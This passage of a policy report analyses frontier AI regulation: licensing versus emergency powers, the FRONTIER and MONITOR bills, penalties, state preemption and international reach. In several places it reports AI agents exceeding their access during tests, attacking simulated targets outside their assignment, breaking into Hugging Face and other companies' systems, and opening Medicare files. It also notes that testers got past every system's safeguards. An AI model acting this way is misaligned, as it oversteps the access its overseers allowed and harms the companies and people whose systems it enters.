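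The administration has been more forceful in individual cases. It made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, and OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* describes an August letter in which five Democratic senators cited both cases, called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a statutory framework.

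Rep. Lieu's office said that the Commerce Department had shut down the systems in the Anthropic case under an export law, and called this use of the law awkward. The two accounts are compatible. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the restriction covered people inside the country. A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities may have to turn the service off for everyone.

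Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR's approval requirement would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. This is partly right, because the administration has shown that it can restrict a leading model, and a company that knows this will probably talk to officials before a release. But the June order rejects mandatory approval, and in the Anthropic case the administration restricted access to particular models under a law written for exports. MONITOR would require every covered developer to apply for approval and would forbid release until the regulator agreed. That duty doesn't exist now, even if some companies already behave as though it did.

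Trump seems content with the present arrangement. He said in September that the government's existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters.

The FRONTIER Act would partly limit this improvisation. Its emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But this rule applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. If the Commerce Department said it was restricting a model because a foreign rival might benefit, it could probably still use export law, which would leave the government freer to act against that lesser danger than against a catastrophic one.

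### GPT-6 Astra under three of these powers

OpenAI flagged on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and confirmed the rating on September 1. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is "Critical" if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI itself chose these restrictions and judged whether they were enough.

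If the release had required approval, as under MONITOR, with the deadlines of the American AI Security Act, a full review would have delayed it by between three and 58 days, depending mainly on when OpenAI applied. If OpenAI had applied on August 7, the first 30 days would have ended on September 6 and the extension on October 6. If it had applied on September 1, they would have ended on October 1 and October 31.

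The "Critical" rating describes what the model can do without its safeguards, so it would not have decided the application. The reviewers would have had to judge whether the refusals in the public version could withstand attacks. By the end of 2025, UK government testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined, so a rule requiring unbreakable refusals would have blocked Astra and probably every rival. The regulator would instead have needed a standard for how much skill and time an attack must take. A sensible license might have looked a lot like what OpenAI did, with full access for vetted defenders and a restricted version for everyone else, except that OpenAI could not have loosened those terms by itself a month later.

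Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, Astra could have gone on sale unless the Secretary intervened. A provisional order served on September 2 could have lasted until October 17, and a final order issued on October 17 would have run until January 15, 2027. The order could have restricted only the model's cyber abilities. It could also have restricted the company's internal use of the model, which a deployment license would not have covered.

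Even a mild order requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult to make for Astra. The UK institute's tests showed that the model would attack simulated targets outside its assignment when the cyber safeguards were off, but not that the version on sale was about to help cause fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An honest Secretary might therefore have had no power to make OpenAI's own precautions binding. Astra was dangerous enough to deserve a second opinion before release, but it was not clearly an emergency, and only the licensing model deals with such a case.

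In Europe, the Commission already had the power to act. Astra easily counted as a model with systemic risk if OpenAI offered it there, and under the EU Code of Practice the Commission would normally have received a report on the model by the day of release. The Commission could have asked questions, tested the model and then requested a restriction or a recall. Each step takes time, and customers would have been using Astra in the meantime. The delay would have mattered less than if OpenAI had published the weights, because a recall works for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

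### Who gains from a license

Many critics think licensing would mostly protect the companies that already have licenses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the market. If thousands of products relied on a handful of approved models, a single flaw could affect them all. They also doubted that governments could keep powerful models from people who would misuse them for long, because the cost of training a given model keeps falling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they proposed focusing on resilience, meaning stronger defenses for the likely targets of an attack.

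Supporters reply that a compute threshold exempts small firms, since a model at the 10²⁶ threshold costs well over $100 million to train at ordinary cloud prices. The paperwork costs little by comparison, but waiting for approval costs more. A startup with one product and expenses of $50 million a month would spend about $100 million during a 60-day review before making its first sale, while a large rival could rely on income from its existing models. A regulator could help by starting its review during training, or by giving a company with no other model on the market a shorter deadline. The objection is a good reason for such measures, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that its designers should actively resist this.

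The argument from falling costs is harder to answer. Licensing cannot keep a capability from spreading forever, and a threshold that is never lowered will eventually fail to cover models that have it. But licensing can delay the spread by a year or two, which is useful if hospitals and software companies fix their systems in that time. On this view, licensing and resilience complement each other, but licensing will achieve very little if the government neglects those defenses.

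### Open research

Anderljung and colleagues thanked Jeremy Howard, a researcher who co-founded the AI education group fast.ai, for feedback on their paper. He published a long rebuttal the same month, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will use it safely. He would regulate what people do with models. He argues that licensing would leave the unrestricted versions with a few companies and governments, which could use that power against everyone else, while outside researchers would lose the ability to study the technology or build defenses with it.

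The release of Astra supports Howard's point about unrestricted versions, because it created two classes of user and OpenAI decided who got the full version. But Howard's alternative has a drawback that was hypothetical in 2023. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights, defenders and attackers would all have had the full version, and no court or agency could have reversed the release.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open models should show the marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that most studies had not done this. A licensing authority could adopt the same test. A model with nearly the same abilities as one whose weights are already public adds little danger, so the authority should approve it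 quickly, but it should closely examine the first open release at a new level of capability.

License conditions are of little use when a model's weights are first released. A regulator can require a company to keep its filters on, but it can't supervise strangers who remove them. It is therefore largely limited to allowing or refusing the release, and cautious officials will tend to refuse. One compromise is to allow access through the developer's servers first and consider releasing the weights after six months or a year. This would delay academics' access to the weights without ruling it out.

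### Delay

Adam Thierer has long argued that innovators should be free to try things without asking permission. Drug approval is the standard evidence for him and others who worry about delay. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter approval rules the US Congress passed in 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better on average. Later economists attributed part of the fall to other causes, but few doubt that the rules delayed new drugs.

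An agency has a reason to be slow, because it will be blamed if it approves a product that kills people, while the people who would have benefited from an earlier approval rarely learn of it. Better funding can speed up reviews. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and tied the fees to deadlines, and review times fell by roughly half over the next decade.

AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because better models now replace the leading ones within a few months, and a two-month review would take up a large part of a model's commercial life. Delay can also make people less safe. Defenders can use a model like Astra to find software flaws they need to patch, and they are worse off if a rival country's attackers get an equivalent model while the defenders' version awaits approval. This is a good argument for quickly approving limited releases to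 defenders, but it doesn't require releasing the same abilities to everyone on the same day.

### Political abuse

A government that can withhold a license can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. During the Watergate scandal, allies of President Richard Nixon challenged the broadcast licenses of two Florida television stations owned by the *Washington Post*'s parent company. White House tapes later showed that Nixon had talked about making license renewals a problem for the paper. The stations kept their licenses, but the company's share price fell sharply and the legal fight was expensive. An official in charge of approving language models would face the same temptation, because the models answer questions about politicians.

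The five senators also warned that companies and governments may switch to Chinese models if they think Washington might cut off an American model without explanation. One of the five, Adam Schiff, announced the MONITOR Act four months later, so he evidently thinks a license with written rules would be more predictable than the present system.

He may be right, because rejecting licensing does not remove the government's leverage. The Anthropic case happened without any licensing law, and the company's customers had no published standard to consult. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asks for "a fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment. The FRONTIER Act offers this kind of procedure, with written reasons, conditions for ending an order and notice to Congress. But it gives the whole power to one cabinet secretary, whom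 the president can fire at will, and it delays the first court review. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to pressure.

### Licensing without good tests

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) argues that many proposals would require regulators to do things nobody yet knows how to do. Licensing depends on an agreed measure of safety and officials who can apply it. Without them, licensing may take a lot of effort and still let dangerous models through. The paper also warns that regulatory goals can conflict, as when a strict entry requirement makes models safer but reduces competition.

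Narayanan and Kapoor pushed the criticism further in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model that writes a marketing email cannot determine whether the link in it leads to a shop or a fraud. The harm depends on context, so testing the model alone can't establish whether it is safe. The argument is convincing for fraud but much less so for an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, because the model's own conduct is then dangerous.

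Staffing also limits any review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement for testing before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity." It adds that with roughly five leading developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The FRONTIER Act does little to ease the staffing concern. Its July text introduces the official in charge through an entry in its list of definitions, so the title of a LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, is a fair complaint.

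One reply is that a license can depend on things officials can check, such as whether the weights are secure, whether a shutdown works and whether outsiders had time to test the model. Another is that bad tests leave everyone uncertain under any system, so the law has to decide who bears the consequences. A license puts them on the developer, which has to make its case before selling the model, while an emergency power puts them on the public, because the government has to make its case before acting. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition favored putting the burden on developers for the most advanced systems, asking for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment. People who think most new models are harmless will reasonably prefer an emergency power.

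### When a delay is worth its cost

The disagreement about delay comes down to a comparison. A review before release is worth having if

p × a × L > C

Here p is the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe if nobody reviewed it, a is the share of the expected harm that the review would prevent, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and C is the cost of the delay.

Take the hypothetical model from the FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test, with benefits of $20 billion a year and a feared catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Assume that a review takes 60 days, that the benefits of those days are lost for good and that the review averts a quarter of the expected harm. The delay then costs about $3.3 billion, and the review pays if

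p > $3.3 billion ÷ (0.25 × $10 trillion) ≈ 0.0013, or about one in 760

All of these numbers are assumptions, and changing one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Changed assumption | The review pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 760 |
| The catastrophe is a cyberattack that costs $100 billion | 13 percent |
| Tests are weak, and the review averts only 5 percent of the harm | 1 in 150 |
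| The model adds only $2 billion a year to what existing models provide | 1 in 7,600 |

The size of the catastrophe makes the largest difference. Somebody worried about an engineered pandemic will accept a universal 60-day wait at a probability that no test could confirm or rule out, but the wait is hard to justify if the worry is expensive cyberattacks. Weak tests raise the required probability fivefold, so the objection about testing is serious but not decisive. The last row matters in a fast-moving market because customers waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one.

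This comparison still overstates the case for licensing, because the realistic alternative is an emergency power. If such a power averted a tenth of the expected harm, and officials used it on one model in 20 for 45 days, its average cost would be only about $0.12 billion per model. Replacing it with the 60-day review would avert another 15 percent of the expected harm and cost about $3.2 billion more per model, which would be worthwhile only if the probability were above about one in 470.

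An emergency order issued after an open-weight model is released prevents almost no harm, because copies are already in circulation. The full cost of the review must therefore be weighed against the full quarter of the harm that it prevents, and the probability needed to justify the review falls back to one in 760. On these assumptions, the case for a license is strongest for open releases at the frontier, where Howard and other defenders of open research also have the most to lose.

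## Who enforces the rules, and with what penalties

A reporting duty or a halt order works only if a company expects to be penalized for ignoring it. In the EU, the European Commission can investigate a developer and fine it directly. In the United States, enforcement would fall mostly to attorneys general, who have to sue and persuade a court.

### The enforcers

The Commission's AI Office oversees every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy staff, and frontier models are only part of its work. In May 2026 it still depended on companies' goodwill to see the newest models. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission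 has been able to demand access since August 2026. It is also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

In California, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, although incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he is building in-house expertise through an AI oversight program, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Illinois also relies on its attorney general. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will collect companies' filings, and the attorney general will bring the cases.

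Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules and read the reports but could not fine anyone. Only the Justice Department, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue for penalties. The bill also gives the new office no budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft had put CAISI in charge, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July text dropped these provisions, and the only fees it allows would cover the cost of the company registry. A separate House Science Committee text (2026) would have the Commerce Department establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days, but Congress would have to pass that too.

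State attorneys general could partly make up for a weak federal office, but the bill lets the federal government block their cases. Once the Justice Department sues a developer, states may not start a case over the same violations, and a court must suspend any they have already started, according to the bill text that Trahan's office published. A state case can resume only if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a mild case and settle it, which might end the states' cases as well.

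### What a violation costs

The table applies each maximum to a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue that commits one violation lasting 30 days.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
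| FRONTIER Act (July text), most duties | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if willful | $300 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | $60 million or $600 million |
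| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million |

The company takes in about $2.3 million an hour, so its revenue matches California's maximum penalty in 26 minutes, FRONTIER's $30 million in about 13 hours, and the European maximum in 11 days. At $1 million a day, a violation would have to last 600 days to cost as much as the European maximum.

A flat penalty takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer with $100 million in annual revenue, 30 days of penalties under FRONTIER would cost up to 30 percent of that amount. The 30-day maximum equals the European maximum at $1 billion in revenue, and above that the European maximum is higher.

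How a court counts violations can change these figures a lot. If a company failed to report ten incidents, each for 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $300 million under FRONTIER but $10 million under California's SB 53, which does not treat each day as a separate violation.

Victims have little role in enforcement. SB 53 does not let them sue for its penalties, though they can still bring ordinary negligence claims. FRONTIER would also shield licensed verifiers. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier that approved the model only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might attract more firms to a market that has too few, but it would remove one of the few reasons verifiers have to avoid being too lenient.

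### The chance of being caught

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that the authorities detect and prove the violation, F is the fine they would actually impose, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose the $20 billion company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of promised safety tests. A $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of punishment were above one in 12. A $30 million fine would not, because the company would come out $20 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

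But regulators rarely impose the maximum. In July 2026, etailment reported, the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. The fine was about 0.25 percent of its parent company's 2025 revenue. If the Commission fined the hypothetical company $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 83 percent to deter a violation, so a high maximum fine does not remove the need for inspectors.

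Violations are hard to detect, for the same reasons that reporting and audits are necessary, and they are also hard to prove. A prosecutor using SB 53 has to show that a company misreported something or broke its own framework, and a breach is hard to show if the framework is vague. The Commission has to show that a provider acted intentionally or negligently, but it can fine a provider for ignoring an information request or answering it misleadingly, which is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

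Courts can also order a company to change its behavior, and FRONTIER would let attorneys general seek such an order along with a fine. An order to stop a training run until its containment works could cost a company with billions in revenue far more than $30 million.

### The enforcement record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set of requests, the office asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Much of its early work therefore concerned copyright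 rather than catastrophic risk.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. The requests covered the Hugging Face breach and the three intrusions by Anthropic's models. The EU AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

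Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act has exemptions for research, and both companies were testing models when the breaches happened. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has also asked whether the incidents affected organizations based in the EU. The sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It has announced no fine under these rules.

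California went to court first. Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and did not answer detailed questions from his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents." OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. AI from Anthropic, Google and Meta did also get into other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

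The reported claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both far older than SB 53. One would expect this if SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. There is no public sign that California has brought any case under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the suit's main threat is probably a court order on how OpenAI tests its models. If Bonta wins, he will show that a state can act against a careless developer without a frontier AI statute. But a judge will have to decide what counts as careful testing, with little law to guide the decision.

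Other states have asked questions without suing. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*. Bird is a Republican, as is Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, who announced that he had joined the coalition. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa in November, along with those in Georgia, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The coalition's leadership may therefore change in January.

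The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs over risks to consumers. According to Adevărul, Reuters called it the first US law enforcement inquiry to focus on the dangers of autonomous agents. The FTC can order a company to end an unfair or deceptive practice, but it generally can't fine a company for a first offense.

### From executive order to federal floor

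The states could lose this role through federal preemption. A president can't repeal a state statute by decree, so the Trump administration has needed either legislation from Congress or indirect pressure.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The order also threatened to withhold money from a $42.5 billion broadband program. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the effort had stalled by the following June, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Federal Communications Commission had also explored preempting state AI laws under its own authority.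 California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general opposed this in a letter (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

The June 2026 discussion draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In return, large developers would have faced federal duties during that period. States could still have regulated how people use AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software industry groups among the supporters, and Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO labor federation among the critics. The freeze would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it covered a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking, as Saxena reported.

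The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the subject to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it dropped the three-year limit. As a result, states would have lost less authority, but permanently. The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations," and a state could argue that a statute already in force is not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan clearly meant to include such statutes, since it named three of them as targets.

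The other problem is that federal duties would start at 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state rules would cover developers of AI models of any size. A state could not require a safety report from a company whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, even though federal law would require nothing from that company. As algorithms improve, more dangerous models would fall below the federal threshold, and the Under Secretary could not lower it to cover them.

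Bonta's lawsuit would probably have survived, because the July text exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. OpenAI could still have argued that a court order prescribing its safety tests was in effect a new obligation.

Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, leaving more protective state laws in force. American health privacy law already works this way, and it shows that "more protective" has to be judged provision by provision. For example, a federal 72-hour reporting deadline would override California's 15-day deadline but not a state deadline of 24 hours. Rules that differ without being clearly stronger or weaker, such as incompatible formats for the same report, will be harder to judge. Trahan had not published bill text as of Broadband Breakfast's November 26 report, so nobody yet knows who would decide those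 cases.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praising the July bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. If one state required a company to publish a test result and another required it to keep the result secret, the company could not obey both. A strict rule in a large state can also bind people elsewhere who never voted for it. No state can match the federal government's classified intelligence about foreign attackers and weapons.

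One argument for state regulation is that Congress has passed no frontier AI law, while California's statute gave New York, Illinois and the federal drafters something to copy and improve. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis described states as laboratories that could try policies without risk to the rest of the country. His description fits disclosure rules well but not shutdown orders, because one state's order could take a model offline everywhere.

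Differences between state laws have caused few problems so far, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar and apply to a few companies that can afford lawyers in all three states. Compliance would cost more if states started setting their own technical standards or licenses. A national rule would therefore be most valuable for tests and powers to order a halt, where conflicting state demands would do real damage, and least valuable for incident reports, where filing a second form costs a large developer very little.

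Uniform rules can also have more than one enforcer. The July bill would have let attorneys general across the country enforce one federal standard. In TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, Bonta said "the more watchdogs, the better," and that state enforcement could work alongside federal legislation. Representative Ted Lieu accepts preemption in principle once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but has said he would reject a bill that treats the federal rules as a ceiling.

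### When companies ask to be regulated

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Capture can also happen without bad intent, when officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or grow too deferential, as the New York Fed's bank examiners did.

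Frontier AI has most of the conditions for regulatory capture. Its few companies know far more than the agencies and pay far better. They have also asked for rules. Anthropic has drafted a bill, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Stigler's version only partly fits these proposals. Anthropic's thresholds exempt small companies, so its bill would not burden the startups that an incumbent would most want to keep out. A large competitor that had done less safety work would have to catch up, which would help Anthropic and might also help the public. Companies could also gain by accepting a modest federal law in exchange for an end to stricter state laws, in which case they could sincerely support regulation and still end up with less of it.

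AI companies want different things from regulation, and legislators can use their disagreements over burdensome rules to find out which provisions would constrain them. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic has also suggested a waiting period before a new model can be used to help build a stronger one, which would slow its own research. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI sued to block California's training-data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft's audits and data sharing also drew some industry resistance.

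Support from Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore weak evidence against a bill, but a good reason to read the thresholds and the preemption clause closely. Having several enforcers also helps limit company influence, because a company may win over one office in the Commerce Department but would struggle to win over dozens of elected attorneys general from both parties.

### The administration's case against mandates

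The Trump administration objects to mandates, arguing that they would make the United States lose its lead in AI. In its legislative framework of March 2026, it sets "global AI dominance" as the national goal and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. It would leave oversight to existing agencies with expertise in their sectors and to "industry-led standards," as Lennett describes. It asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens," but would let states enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers.

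After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy," according to WLRN. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, is a partial example. It backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the leading brand stay ahead. Public health groups also supported it, and Philip Morris did not go bankrupt. An industry leader's support for regulation is unusual, but it doesn't show that the regulation would be ruinous or that the danger is invented.

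The administration has a stronger case when it says that the government already has powers it can use. Bonta's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry both rely on general laws, and neither required Congress to act. But these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't specify in advance what a developer must do.

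## What national rules cannot reach, and the international bodies proposed

California can sue OpenAI because the company operates there, and the European Commission can fine it because the company sells there. Most governments have much less influence over the few frontier developers. Australia had to wait until September 2026 for OpenAI to reveal that one of its agents had opened Medicare files in June.

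*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the companion to the 2023 white paper on frontier regulation. It argues that a country's rules may fail to manage the risks of AI even on its own territory, because AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. Companies can also leave, model weights can leak or appear abroad, and governments can relax their rules because they fear a rival. A country or bloc with a large market can partly remedy these problems by letting companies sell there only if they follow its rules.

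### Rules as the price of entry

The law professor Anu Bradford named this mechanism in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*. If a market is too valuable to abandon and its regulator is strict and competent, foreign companies will meet its rules to sell there. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, they will sell the compliant version everywhere. Apple, for example, gave its new iPhones a USB-C socket worldwide in 2023, after the EU required a common charger.

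In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect". His main example was car emissions. California set strict limits, carmakers met them to keep selling in the state, and other governments copied the limits. New York similarly brought its frontier AI law close to California's SB 53.

Only some of the safety measures that one country requires of AI companies carry over to other countries. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so if Europe requires it to test the model during training or protect the weights from theft, everyone benefits. But the company can easily apply filters, customer checks and reporting in one country and skip them in another. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted this kind of partial spread, with parts of the EU's AI rules influencing companies and lawmakers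 elsewhere.

### Harm that starts abroad

An attacker in one country can use a model from a second country against a hospital in a third. The third country's government can control which models its own residents buy, but that does not stop the attack.

Access rules help only if the developer also wants customers in the hospital's country. The government there can then ask how the company secures its models and tests its safeguards, and better practices will protect people everywhere. Access rules are also weak for models that are not yet on sale, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach.

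A country's power to make an AI developer follow its rules depends heavily on the size of its market. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, with a fifth of it from Europe and a hundredth from Australia, and keeps 30 percent as profit. Leaving Europe would cost it $1.2 billion a year, while leaving Australia would cost $60 million. If a safety rule costs $200 million a year to follow, the company will follow it to stay in Europe but not to stay in Australia. A country with a market of Australia's size therefore has to rely on larger markets or act with other countries.

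### Companies that leave

Companies sometimes warn that strict rules will drive them out. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

Access rules deal with this problem better than with any of the others. A company that moves its headquarters to Singapore must still comply with the AI Act to offer its model in Paris, and the Act generally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Supporters of California's SB 1047 likewise argued in 2024 that companies could not escape the bill by moving, because it would have covered those that did business in the state wherever they were based.

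A developer would also find it difficult to move the work itself to a country with weak rules, because few countries already have enough chips. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

A company can withhold a product from a market with strict rules. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the license did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the weights of the versions that process images. Europe's rules kept these versions out of the EU, at least under the license, but did not change what Meta released elsewhere.

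Access rules also miss companies that sell only what their models produce. A developer could train a dangerous model in a permissive country, use it there to design drugs or software, and export the results to the strict market without the model ever entering it.

### Stolen and published weights

Access rules influence people who want to sell something, so they usually don't deter a thief who copies a model's weights. The rules can help only before the theft, by making developers protect their weights, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Their effect on open-weight models depends on whether the publisher has foreign business to lose, as Alibaba does because it sells cloud services abroad.

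How much this gap matters depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the overall frontier by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its 2024 estimate, which used other methods, was about a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the lag at four to eight months.

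These estimates are about a year old, and the field changes quickly. They describe general ability, so the gap could be shorter or longer for a specific skill such as hacking. Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a model that matches a rival's scores may still be worse in practice.

Even so, the estimates show roughly what a national stop order can achieve. Suppose the US government uses the emergency powers in the July text of the FRONTIER Act on the day a closed model would have gone on sale. It starts with a 45-day provisional order, then issues a 90-day final order and keeps renewing it.

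| Lag of open-weight models | Equivalent model appears | Status of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About day 91 | Halfway through the first final order |
| 4 months | About day 122 | Two weeks before the first final order ends |
| 8 months | About day 243 | In its second renewal |
| 12 months | About day 365 | In its third renewal |

Once an equivalent model is released, attackers can use it, and a government order keeping the original off the market mainly restricts the company that obeyed. The government could still be right that the original model was dangerous, but its order would protect far fewer people.

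Even a three-month lag can help defenders, especially if they can use the restricted model to find flaws. The order might also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which they can't do without access to those models. But one government can only delay the spread of a capability unless the governments of the countries catching up also act.

### Governments that fear falling behind

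A government that loosens its rules gets the full economic or military advantage for its own companies, but other countries share the added risk. If it considers only its own interests, it will loosen them when

g > s × Δp × L

Here g is the country's gain, Δp is the increase in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the worldwide loss and s is the country's share of that loss. The world as a whole benefits from loosening only if g is greater than Δp × L.

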